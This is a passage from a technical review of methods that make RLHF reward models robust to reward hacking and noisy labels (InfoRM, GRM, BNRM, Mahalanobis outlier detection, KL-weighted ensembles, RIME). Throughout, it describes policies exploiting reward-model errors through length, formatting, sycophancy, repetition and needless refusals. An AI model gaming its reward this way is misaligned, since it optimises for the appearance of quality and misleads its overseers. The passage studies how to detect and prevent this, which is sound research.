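InfoRM was about as accurate as the standard model on held-out pairs from the training datasets, with a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points in seven of eight cases. It was more accurate on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, it scored 3.8 points higher with Llama2-7B, 2.2 with Llama3-8B, 2.1 with Mistral-7B and 1.2 with Qwen2.5-7B.

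With Qwen2.5-7B, a gain of about one point on RewardBench accompanied a lead of 71.1% to 13.4% in GPT-4's comparisons. Such tests can reveal little about training, because reward models with similar accuracy on fixed pairs can differ greatly in how easily a policy finds answers they overrate.

Miao and colleagues also measured the length of answers from Llama2-7B during training. On two sets of prompts, policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model. This fits the claim that the bottleneck weakens the reward for length. The evidence is less direct than a test of the reward model on pairs of answers of equal quality but different length, because a policy may also write shorter answers if training changes it less.

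### GRM and the hidden states

A new output layer starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors can change the hidden states in ways that damage what the language model had already learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the original layer that predicts words. It reads the same hidden states as the new reward layer, and both train together on the loss

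$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, the second is a text-generation loss, and α sets the balance between them. They call the result a Generalizable Reward Model, or GRM. In the version that they found most stable, the second term raises the probability of writing the preferred answer $y_c$ to prompt x:

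$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(b \ln \pi(y_c \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here π is the probability the word-predicting layer assigns to the whole answer, and b is a fixed scaling factor. Unless the answer is very short, ln π is usually a large negative number, so the loss is roughly −b ln π, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss multiplied by b.

Two other versions use losses based on direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They performed about as well with 400,000 comparisons but worse with 40,000.

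GRM regularises the hidden states without using a reference distribution. It encourages them to retain details that are needed to generate text but not to predict labels, whereas a Gaussian bottleneck penalises any detail that doesn't help to predict labels. Both methods restrict how freely the network's representations can change to fit a few mistaken comparisons.

Yang and colleagues motivate the extra term by imagining an adversarial policy optimised to produce answers with high learned rewards. Under certain assumptions, training the reward model against this policy leads to a loss with text-generation terms. But the derivation assumes an exact relation between the policy and the learned reward, while in GRM the two come from separate output layers that share only the hidden states. The derivation therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it prevents reward hacking.

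Accuracy improved most on data unlike the training set. With the language model Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection, GRM raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the same collection. On HHH-Alignment, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.7%. An ordinary reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons reached only 73.4% there. Freezing the hidden states completely gave poor results, so the reward model needs to adapt them.

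The gains were uneven. With 40,000 comparisons, GRM lowered Gemma 2B's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 64.8% to 61.5%, but raised the larger Mistral-7B's score from 57.9% to 78.6%.

### GRM with 25% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a policy could exploit GRM. They trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, then had each one choose the best of up to 405 answers to every test prompt. With reward models based on Mistral-7B, GRM's chosen answers had an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model's, on a scale that starts from 0. In PPO training with the ordinary model, the gold score soon began to fall while the model's own score rose, but with GRM both scores rose.

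They then flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Overoptimisation worsened for most of the other reward models. GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0, both when choosing among answers and in PPO, and did not decline significantly afterwards.

By our calculation, random flips at this rate make 20,000 labels for close pairs about as informative as 5,000 clean ones. The noise test therefore partly repeats the earlier test of learning from little data, which GRM passed. It doesn't test how GRM handles errors that most annotators share.

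The text-generation loss has no special protection against flipped labels either. When a label is flipped, this loss trains the model to write the worse answer. This may do little harm, since both answers are usually fluent and learning to write either can help preserve the hidden states.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that randomly flipped labels may not represent real noise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the error-detection tool Cleanlab to look for possible labelling errors in public datasets. Cleanlab flagged 39.0% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled. These percentages are not error rates, because a flagged label may reflect a hard question or a different standard, and HH-RLHF deliberately combines two objectives.

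Pan and colleagues remove suspicious labels from training instead of limiting the latent space. Their method, SelectiveRM, drops a chosen fraction of the data, starting with labels that conflict with those of similar answers. It outperformed fourteen other methods for noisy labels in their tests, but they did not compare it with InfoRM or GRM. An unusual but sincere preference would also conflict with the labels of similar answers, so SelectiveRM could drop it too.

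### Tests by another group and a sparse variant

The most useful outside comparison comes from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, who tested InfoRM and GRM against their own method, BNRM. BNRM also regularises a latent space but replaces the Gaussian reference with a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and can favour values near zero. Each answer gets a list of non-negative factors, and the reward is their weighted sum:

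$$\hat r(x, y) = \sum_{k} \theta_k \Phi_k$$

Each answer has its own factors θ, while the weights Φ are the same for all answers. KL penalties pull both towards the gamma distribution, so only a few factors contribute much to any score. A factor common to many answers, such as elaborate formatting, can lose its influence if its weight shrinks to zero.

The table shows accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback.

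| Reward model | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 64.5% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| GRM | 71.5% | 66.8% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 71.2% | 73.9% | 79.2% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

For Gemma 2B, the standard and GRM figures repeat those in Yang and colleagues' paper, so they don't confirm GRM independently. The InfoRM figures give some independent evidence that InfoRM performs better on unfamiliar data. But with Gemma 2, InfoRM was slightly less accurate than the standard model on held-out pairs. Replacing the original Gemma with Gemma 2 improved the standard model's RewardBench score by 11.2 points, more than any of the three regularisers did.

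In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. Duan and colleagues found that the standard model based on Gemma 2B chose correctly in 33.6% of these pairs and GRM in 32.0%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. Preserving the ability to write text, as GRM does, evidently doesn't stop a reward model from favouring style. BNRM reduced the correlation between answer length and reward on these pairs from 0.488 to 0.123.

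Duan and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter language models on the different rewards and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. Some of the averages printed in the paper do not match the scores beside them, so the table gives recalculated averages.

| Language model | Before PPO | With InfoRM | With BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 67.4% | 75.0% |
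| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

BNRM's gains are therefore 7.5 and 0.2 points, not the 12.2 and 6.6 the paper reports. Two of the eight benchmarks account for 94% of the larger gain. InfoRM left average performance almost unchanged, which suggests it did not damage the abilities the benchmarks test. However, the benchmarks don't measure how well answers match people's preferences.

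Another approach targets known biases directly. For length bias, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) records whether the preferred answer in each pair is longer than the rejected one, and trains the reward model to rely less on that difference. It applies the same idea to formatting and to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The developer has to identify the bias first, but can then target it even when most labels support it, which a general bottleneck can't do.

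### What gold models and model judges can show

A gold reward model provides a score that the policy never trains on. If the learned score rises while the gold score falls, that is good evidence of overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the learned reward. Collecting enough human judgments to track this throughout training would be expensive.

The reverse inference is weaker because the gold model also learned from comparisons and may have picked up the same biases as the model under test. In half of Yang and colleagues' experiments, both models were versions of Mistral-7B. If both overrate long answers, a policy can raise both scores by writing longer answers, and the plot will show steady improvement. Yet people may judge wordy or repetitive answers poorly even when they score well (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

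Like the true reward in the robot experiments, a gold model gives every answer a single score, so these tests can't show what happens to a minority's preferences either.

As a judge, GPT-4 is more independent of the reward model than a gold model from the same family. Its consistent biases are a more serious concern than its random errors, which would push wins and losses closer together and make InfoRM's lead look smaller. Pan and colleagues note that model judges often favour wordy but incorrect answers. With Llama2-7B, InfoRM's policies wrote shorter answers, so this bias would have counted against them, and their lead on helpfulness is probably not a result of length.

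Harmlessness is harder to judge because people disagree about when a chatbot should refuse. Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to identify reward hacking, and their guidelines listed excessive caution as a sign of it. Someone who wants more refusals might find an answer appropriate even if GPT-4 flags it as too cautious. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's win rates depend on the wording of its instructions, and they chose the prompt with the highest reported agreement with people. High average agreement can hide large differences on contested questions, and one model's judgements don't show how people would disagree.

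In a small human check of BNRM, Duan and colleagues had two experts compare its answers with those of the original Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 50 pairs. Their combined result was 51% wins and 31% losses, close to the 50% and 22% from the newer judge GPT-4.1 on the full benchmark. But the combined figures don't show how much the experts differed. One gave BNRM 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 ties, and that gap between wins and losses could easily be chance. The other gave it 25 wins, 10 losses and 15 ties.

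## Distance from the reference distribution as confidence or as warning

A reward model with a latent space gives each input both a score and a distance from a reference distribution. Researchers have interpreted that distance in opposite ways. Xue and colleagues take a large distance as a sign that a reward model has learned something about the input, so they give its score more weight. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao and colleagues lower the reward of answers far from the reference distribution, because they take the distance as a sign that an answer exploits the reward model.

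### Weighting an ensemble by KL divergence

Xue and colleagues train N reward models and combine their scores separately at every step. Let $\mathrm{KL}_i$ be the KL divergence between model i's latent distribution for that step and the standard Gaussian. Model i then gets the weight

$$G_i = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{KL}_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{KL}_j)}$$

and the final reward is the weighted sum of the N scores. Their reasoning is that a model with no information about a step will output the reference distribution, because any departure from it raises the penalty. A large divergence would then mean that the model has found something in the input that helps it predict labels. Xue and colleagues assume the exponential form and don't derive it.

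Suppose three models have divergences of 0.5, 0.5 and 4 nats. The third gets 94% of the weight and nearly determines the reward. With divergences of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.02 nats, the third gets 34%, so the combined reward is almost a plain average. The weights depend only on the differences between divergences, and a model gets twice the weight of another when its divergence is 0.69 nats higher.

Differences that large should be rare at the constraint strength Xue and colleagues used (φ = 100), where the mean divergence at the optimum is at most 0.0069 nats per step. A model with that mean divergence, combined with two models at zero, would get 33.5% of the weight instead of an equal 33.3%. No model could reach 0.69 nats on more than 1% of steps (our arithmetic).

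Yet Xue and colleagues report that the weighting made a clear difference. On Walker, agents trained with a plain average of the scores suffered "severe fluctuations", while those trained with the KL weights learned much more steadily. Several things could reconcile this with the bound:

- A few steps may have large divergences. The bound covers the steps in labelled segments, but the policy also learns from behaviour that no annotator has compared, and the divergence there could be much larger.
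- The code may average the penalty over the latent dimensions but not do so when it computes the weights. With 16 dimensions, the bound would rise to 0.11 nats. A model at 0.11 nats, combined with two at zero, would still get only 36% of the weight.
- Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, which would also explain how the agents learned anything at φ = 100. Divergences could then be large, but some of them would reflect incomplete training instead of knowledge. An uninformative encoder that places every input at 2 with spread 1 would get 7.4 times the weight of a model at the reference.
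- The difference may be chance, since the comparison covers one task and five runs.

The single reward model also did poorly on this task, which makes the weighted ensemble's better result harder to explain. With weights of 94%, 3% and 3%, an ensemble behaves much like a single model. With nearly equal weights, it behaves like a plain average, which also did worse. The weighting can therefore help only if the weights are moderately unequal, or if the dominant model changes from step to step and is usually the right one. Xue and colleagues don't report the weights or the number of models. A plot of the weights from one run would rule out several of these explanations.

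### Divergence as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Research on image classifiers supports the opposite reading. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained a bottleneck classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They tested whether an image's KL divergence, which they call its rate, could separate ordinary test pictures from unfamiliar ones.

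The table compares the rate with entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes. Each figure is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. Temperature scaling divides the network's outputs by a constant, here 100, before converting them to probabilities.

| Unfamiliar images | Rate, with bottleneck | Entropy, with bottleneck | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, ordinary network with temperature scaling |
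|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 97.6% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.7% | 83.2% | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Clothes upside down | 89.7% | 86.4% | 85.6% | 92.1% |
| Clothes mirrored | 68.7% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 67.8% |

The rate beat the unscaled entropies on all four kinds of image. An ordinary network with temperature scaling did better than the rate on two of them, so a bottleneck is a useful detector but not clearly the best one.

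Alemi and colleagues also used the rate to find mistakes on ordinary clothing pictures. It separated wrong classifications from right ones 84.7% of the time, compared with 91.2% for entropy. So the classifier tended to make more mistakes where the divergence was high, which makes it hard to justify treating high divergence as confidence.

A high rate can also occur with a confident prediction. The network classified one picture as a handbag with high confidence but gave it a high rate, apparently because of its unusually long handle. Other pictures had a low rate even though the network's predictions were split between two classes. How unusual an input is therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to judge.

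However, the classifier's reference distribution was a mixture of 200 Gaussians fitted during training to the latent vectors of the clothing pictures, so an input close to it resembles the training data. Xue and colleagues use a fixed standard Gaussian, and an input can be close to that because the encoder passes on little information about it. A familiar step that is clearly good may have to lie further from the Gaussian.

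### Hacked answers as outliers

Miao and colleagues measure how far an answer lies, in the latent space, from the answers that the fine-tuned language model gave before reinforcement learning. They first reported in *InfoRM* that answers exploiting the reward model tended to lie far from these initial answers. The 2025 extension found the same pattern with four language models and fifteen sets of prompts.

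They had no record of which answers were hacked, so they used GPT-4 to label them. It checked one prompt and answer at a time for three faults: severe repetition, refusal of a harmless request, and text largely irrelevant to the question. An answer with any of these counted as hacked.

These criteria favour the finding somewhat. A fine-tuned chatbot rarely repeats itself at length or wanders off the subject, so answers with those faults differ from its own almost by definition. A fluent answer containing a false claim that annotators tend to believe would meet none of the three criteria, so GPT-4 would label it normal. The results show that distance can reveal gross deterioration, but they are much weaker evidence that it reveals subtle reward hacking.

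The extension measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the initial answers vary in each direction. If their latent vectors have mean m and covariance matrix C, an answer with latent vector z lies at distance

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top C^{-1}(z-m)}$$

Suppose the initial answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one dimension and 0.1 in another, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. A shift of 0.5 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 along the first dimension and 5 along the second, while the Euclidean distance is 0.5 in both cases. When Miao and colleagues compared the measures for Llama2-7B on one set of prompts, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones.

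Miao and colleagues conclude that the detector works only in InfoRM's latent space, because the outliers in an ordinary reward model without a bottleneck were more scattered and often weren't hacked responses.

### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

Miao and colleagues use a significance test to decide when a new answer is too far from the initial answers. If the initial answers' latent vectors follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The p-value of a new answer is the probability that an initial answer would lie at least as far away. They flag the new answer as hacked if p is below 0.01.

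With 128 dimensions, one of the two sizes tested, a typical initial answer lies at a distance of about 11.3, and the test flags anything beyond about 13.0 (our calculation). The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers that the test flags. It should be about 1% for a policy that hasn't changed.

The test assumes that the latent vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, which real ones may not. Miao and colleagues filter out the more distant samples to bring the distribution closer to a Gaussian. They also transform the latent vectors, which makes hacked answers stand out more. If the filter removes unusual but acceptable initial answers, the test will flag similar answers from the trained policy too often. Running the test on initial answers left out of the estimate would show how often it raises false alarms.

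With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, while with InfoRM it stayed low throughout. Part of that difference may come from measuring MOP in the latent space of InfoRM's own encoder. Training a policy on InfoRM's rewards is less likely to move it far in that space, regardless of how people would judge its answers.

The evidence from early stopping doesn't share this weakness, because GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. On two sets of prompts with Llama2-7B, policies trained on the standard reward model were much better when training stopped as soon as MOP indicated hacking. These early-stopped policies also did better than policies trained with the usual KL penalty on the policy.

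MOP replaced an earlier measure, the Cluster Separation Index, which is the sum of the distances from clusters of the policy's answers to the nearest initial answers, weighted by cluster size. In one training run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. It has no natural threshold and grows with the number of answers, whereas MOP is a percentage.

### Subtracting the distance from the reward

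Information Bottleneck Latent regularisation, or IBL, turns the warning into a penalty. The policy is trained to maximise

$$\hat r(x) - \gamma\, D(z)$$

where x is an answer with its prompt, z is its latent vector, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The best results came at γ = 0.1. In 128 dimensions, a typical initial answer would then lose 1.13 points of reward, one just past the MOP threshold would lose 1.30, and one twice as far away as a typical answer would lose 2.26. The penalty therefore barely affects the ranking of answers near the threshold, and mainly deters extreme ones.

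For the table, GPT-4 compared policies trained with IBL against policies trained with either no penalty or the usual KL penalty on the policy. All the policies were trained on InfoRM's rewards. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the IBL policy won and lost.

| Language model | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | Policy penalty, helpful | Policy penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
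| Llama2-7B | 28.2 won, 24.2 lost | 39.2 won, 16.3 lost | 57.0 won, 13.0 lost | 30.0 won, 24.2 lost |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 won, 19.4 lost | 42.0 won, 20.3 lost | 50.7 won, 15.9 lost | 33.3 won, 27.2 lost |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 won, 20.8 lost | 43.6 won, 17.9 lost | 62.4 won, 16.8 lost | 32.0 won, 26.0 lost |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 won, 28.1 lost | 34.8 won, 19.6 lost | 51.2 won, 17.0 lost | 31.6 won, 27.5 lost |

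Adding IBL to InfoRM gave an average lead over InfoRM alone of about 6 points on helpfulness and 21 on harmlessness. The gain was larger on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still declined late in training. Compared with the policy penalty, IBL was far ahead on helpfulness but only 4 to 6 points ahead on harmlessness, as expected if the policy penalty controls hacking but also blocks real improvements.

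Adding IBL also put InfoRM ahead in comparisons it had previously lost to a standard reward model with a policy penalty. With Llama3-8B, InfoRM went from 2.2 points behind on harmlessness to 23.3 points ahead. With Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 4.0 points behind on PKU-SafeRLHF to 14.9 points ahead.

The win rates are better evidence than MOP here, because IBL directly reduces the distance MOP measures. But they reflect only GPT-4's prediction of the majority view, since GPT-4 was instructed to give the ranking that most people would.

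Miao and colleagues also derive IBL from pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises the lowest reward that is plausible given the labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of latent features and the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the best fit, the lowest plausible reward is the best-fit reward minus a penalty of the same form as IBL.

The paper calls the two "theoretically equivalent", but the assumptions behind that claim don't hold in its experiments. The derivation assumes that InfoRM's decoder is a weighted sum, but it is a small neural network. It treats the labelled answers as samples from the initial model, but the reward models were trained on Anthropic's public comparisons. It also treats the two answers in each pair as independent, although both respond to the same prompt. The derivation makes the penalty plausible, but the evidence for it comes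 from the experiments.

### Ensembles that penalise disagreement

Pessimism doesn't require a latent space. Miao and colleagues tested three methods from Coste and colleagues (2024) for combining ordinary reward models. The first averages the models' scores, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

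Suppose that three models score a step 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and have the divergences 0.5, 0.5 and 4 from the first example. The four rules give the step very different rewards (our arithmetic):

| Rule | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| KL weights | 0.86 |
| Plain average | 0.47 |
| Average minus the variance | 0.37 |
| Lowest score | 0.20 |

If the third model correctly scores good behaviour that the others underrate, the KL weights give the best reward. If its score is wrong, the KL weights push the policy towards that error, while using the lowest score as the reward avoids it. But using the lowest score also gives good behaviour too little reward whenever a single model underrates it.

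In the language-model experiments, caution helped only sometimes. The table shows InfoRM's lead over each ensemble on helpfulness, in percentage points, so a smaller number means the ensemble did better.

| Language model | Plain average | Lowest score | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 33.9 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 39.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
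| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 28.6 | 25.3 |

Taking the lowest score worked best with the two Llama models, while plain averaging worked best with Mistral and Qwen. For each language model, the same method also did best on harmlessness. The methods were compared indirectly, through a common opponent, and the differences for Llama3-8B are small. Still, the results give no general reason to prefer the lowest score to the average.

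All these ensembles also depend on their members making different mistakes. If most annotators favour long answers, every member is likely to learn that preference. The scores will then agree, and neither the variance nor the lowest score will reveal the bias. KL weights can't correct it either, because all the models being weighted share it.

### How both readings can be right

KL weights compare several models on the same input, while MOP compares several answers under one model. So the model furthest from the reference could be the best informed about a given answer, even if answers far from the initial ones are usually worse.

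| | KL weights | MOP and IBL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from | A fixed standard Gaussian | The initial model's answers |
| Input | One step of a robot's behaviour | A whole answer with its prompt |
| Behaviour before training | Mostly unskilled | Already competent |
| New labels during training | Yes | No |
| Effect of a large distance | More weight for that reward model | Less reward for that answer |

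Whether to penalise distance from the reference distribution depends on the starting point. A robot learning to walk must move far from its initial behaviour, so the penalty would discourage learning. But a fine-tuned chatbot already answers most questions sensibly, so a very different answer is more likely to be worse than better.

New labels change the consequences of a scoring mistake. If KL weights give a strange movement too high a score, the robot will try it, and annotators can mark it down in the next round. InfoRM can't correct mistakes this way because its dataset is fixed. Too much caution can make mistakes harder to correct, even with new labels. If a robot's reward model gives a useful movement too low a score, the robot may seldom make it, and annotators will have few chances to correct the score.

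The constraint strengths also differ. On Llama2-7B, InfoRM performed best at φ = 0.1. By the argument used for the robots, this limits the mean divergence at the optimum to about 3.5 nats per answer, which is 500 times the limit per step at φ = 100. Distances in InfoRM's latent space can therefore vary enough to carry information, whereas those in Xue and colleagues' latent space can vary very little unless the code weakened the constraint.

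The two distances are nearly the same if the initial answers' latent vectors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension and the encoder gives every answer the same spread. The KL divergence is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the encoder's mean, plus a constant. KL weights and IBL would use the same quantity in opposite directions, and that difference would come entirely from whether they compare models or answers.

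KL divergence combines how far an encoding's mean is from the reference mean with how much its spread differs from the reference spread. With one latent dimension and a standard normal reference, an encoding with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has a divergence of about 1.81 nats, and so does one with mean 1.9 and standard deviation 1. Weights based on KL divergence would be about the same for both, although the first encoding is precise and central, which fits the idea of confidence better, and the vaguer, displaced one could be an unfamiliar input. The formula has separate terms for the mean and the spread, so researchers could test them separately.

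### Where each reading should fail

KL weights are likely to fail when a reward model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar input. If a walking robot starts to spin on its back, which no labelled segment shows, each encoder has to extrapolate, and nothing in training has kept its output close to the reference for such movements. In one dimension with a standard deviation of 1, a model with a mean of 1 gets 1.6 times the weight of a model at the reference, a mean of 2 gives 7.4 times the weight, and a mean of 3 gives 90 times. The model furthest from the reference would dominate, whether or not its reward for spinning is accurate.

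A network needs information about individual segments to memorise wrong labels, and that information raises its divergence. If one ensemble member has fitted more of the annotators' errors than the others, KL weighting may therefore give it more influence. The method would then amplify the label noise it was designed to suppress, though a strong constraint makes such memorising less likely.

MOP and IBL will probably fail when a good answer differs from anything the initial model would write. If that model gives only final answers to mathematical problems, a policy that learns to show correct working may produce outliers. So might a policy that learns to write well in a dialect rare in the initial answers. IBL would discourage both improvements unless they raised the reward enough to offset the penalty. Some of the clothing classifier's highest rates were likewise for pictures with two pairs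 of trousers instead of one, which it classified correctly.

Conversely, an answer can exploit the reward model while staying close to the reference distribution. If the initial model already writes long answers, slightly longer ones may gain reward while remaining within the normal range. The bottleneck can also discard information that would reveal a fault. If annotators never noticed a certain kind of false claim, the encoder isn't trained to represent it, so a false answer and a true one can have almost the same latent vector and distance from the reference.

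### An experiment to decide between the weightings

The simplest test would use the simulated robots, because their true reward is available. Researchers could train several reward models on the same noisy labels, use each to rank new pairs of segments, and check whether the model with the largest divergence matches the true reward's ranking more often than the others do. Comparing rankings avoids the problem that each model's scores have an arbitrary zero and scale.

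The pairs should include familiar behaviour and behaviour that the policy discovered after the last round of labels. If the high-divergence model does better on both, the confidence reading is right for this task. If it does better on familiar pairs and worse on new ones, the weights should depend on how familiar the input is. Repeating the test at φ = 1, 10 and 100 would show whether the divergences at the published setting are large enough to matter.

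The deciding experiment would then train agents with identical labels, numbers of models and computing budgets, changing only how the scores combine:

- KL weights as published
- reversed KL weights, which favour the model closest to the reference
- a plain average
- the lowest score
- the average minus the variance
- KL weights shuffled at random among the models at each step

Shuffling the weights is an important control because it keeps them just as unequal but removes any link between a model's divergence and its influence. If shuffled weights work as well as the published ones, divergence isn't measuring useful confidence. All the agents should run on at least Walker and Quadruped, with more than five runs each. Each model's scores should also be rescaled to a common range so that models with larger outputs don't dominate the average.

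For language models, an easier test would show whether MOP detects bad answers or merely different ones. Researchers could collect answers from skilled writers or a much stronger model, have people confirm that they are good, and measure how often MOP flags them. They could also include fluent answers that make false claims but stay close to the initial model's style. MOP would count as a general detector of reward hacking only if it passed most of the good answers and flagged most of the false ones.

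## Errors that follow a pattern, and labels from real crowds

Robustness tests usually flip labels at random, as the test of GRM did with a quarter of its training labels, but people's mistakes tend to cluster on pairs that look alike or are hard to follow. Most of the evidence on such errors comes from tests of filtering, which tries to find and remove wrong labels. Latent-space regularisation instead keeps all the labels and limits how closely the reward model can fit them.

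### How RIME sorts labels

*RIME*, the 2024 method for randomly flipped labels, builds on PEBBLE. It relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label is therefore probably wrong if the reward model gives the annotator's choice a very low probability.

Let P be the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. The label's cross-entropy loss is then −ln P, and the filter compares it with two thresholds:

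- Below the lower threshold, the reward model trains on the label as given.
- Above the upper threshold, it trains on the reversed label.
- Between the two, the filter leaves the label out of that training step.

The upper threshold is fixed at 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, so the filter reverses a label when P is below 0.001. The lower threshold changes during training:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + c_t\, s$$

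Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the filter accepted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and α is 0.5. The factor c falls from 3 to 1, so the filter accepts labels with higher losses early on, when unfamiliar behaviour can give correct labels a high loss.

The first two terms come from a bound. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the reward model gives each one a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A wrong label on the same pair then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2.

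The table shows what happens to a wrong label when ρ and s are both 0.5, depending on how far the reward model scores the better segment above the one the annotator chose (our arithmetic).

| Reward gap | Probability of the wrong label | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.12 | Kept | Left out |
| 5 | 0.007 | Left out | Left out |
| 7 | 0.0009 | Reversed | Reversed |

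The filter can't catch errors on close pairs. When two segments have nearly equal scores, a right label and a wrong one both have a loss near ln 2 (about 0.69). The bound separates right labels from wrong ones only if ρ is below ln 2, which requires the reward model to predict every correct label already.

A sincere minority fares worse under RIME's filter than under a latent constraint. If ten out of a hundred annotators want the opposite of what the rest want, the constraint leaves their labels in the training data, where they reduce the fitted reward gap. RIME drops those labels or reverses them before training once the reward model predicts the majority's preference with high confidence.

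### RIME's results and its five students

RIME also gives the reward model a warm start. Before any labels arrive, the reward model learns to predict PEBBLE's exploration reward, so the agent doesn't lose what it learned while exploring. With 30% of an oracle's labels flipped, RIME scored 741 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 431. On Button Press, RIME's success rate was 80% and PEBBLE's was 22%. The warm start alone scored 483 on Walker and the filter alone scored 457, so most of the improvement there required both.

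A simpler filter, which drops the labels with the largest losses, nearly matched RIME on Quadruped (295 against 301) but not on Walker (572 against 741). Label smoothing again made little difference. The developers also tried B-Pref's other annotators, except Stoc. Stoc's errors are the hardest for the filter to find because they fall mostly on close pairs.

*RIME* states, without explaining the figure, that Xue and colleagues needed about 100 times as many labels as RIME. If that ratio holds on Walker, where RIME used 500 to 1,000 labels, they needed 50,000 to 100,000, or roughly 200 to 400 sessions of 256 labels each. Random mistakes should largely average out over that many labels, which makes PEBBLE's poor results in their experiments harder to explain.

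RIME's developers also tested it with five students who had no background in robotics. The students labelled clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, knowing only that it should do a backflip. They gave 100 labels in sessions of ten. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written by hand, yet with RIME the robot learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

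That success suggests that the students' errors were not random flips. If 40% of labels flip at random, each carries only 0.02 nats of information, so 100 of them carry about as much as three perfect labels. The students probably answered the easy questions correctly and the close ones badly, or judged by a standard that differed from the experts' reward function. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

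### Errors that depend on the pair

Li and colleagues tested several forms of feature-dependent noise. They started from an oracle's labels, discarded ties, and corrupted 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the rest, with five runs for each setting. Instead of flipping labels uniformly, they targeted particular pairs:

- Similar pairs are those whose segments lie close together. One version measures the distance directly between the segments, and another measures it in the latent space of a variational autoencoder trained on earlier behaviour.
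- Close calls are pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal total rewards.
- Uneven force means that the segments differ in the torque at the robot's joints, because violent movement looks unstable and may be hard to judge. In the robot-arm tasks, the measure is how far the end of the arm moves.
- Hybrid noise targets close calls that also score highly on one of the other measures.
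- Adversarial noise targets pairs where the reward model finds the wrong answer most plausible, in order to get past RIME's filter.

The close-call noise is harsher than ordinary human uncertainty. A person who can't tell two clips apart is wrong about half the time, but this simulated annotator is wrong about every pair inside the threshold, so more labels on those pairs only add evidence for the wrong preference. An annotator would have to guess on 60% of all pairs to get 30% of the labels wrong.

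The pairs exposed to flipping also change as the learned reward changes, because the learned reward, not the true one, determines which pairs count as close calls. A poorly trained reward model can therefore expose pairs with large differences in true reward to flipping.

### What the patterns did to RIME

The table gives RIME's average final return.

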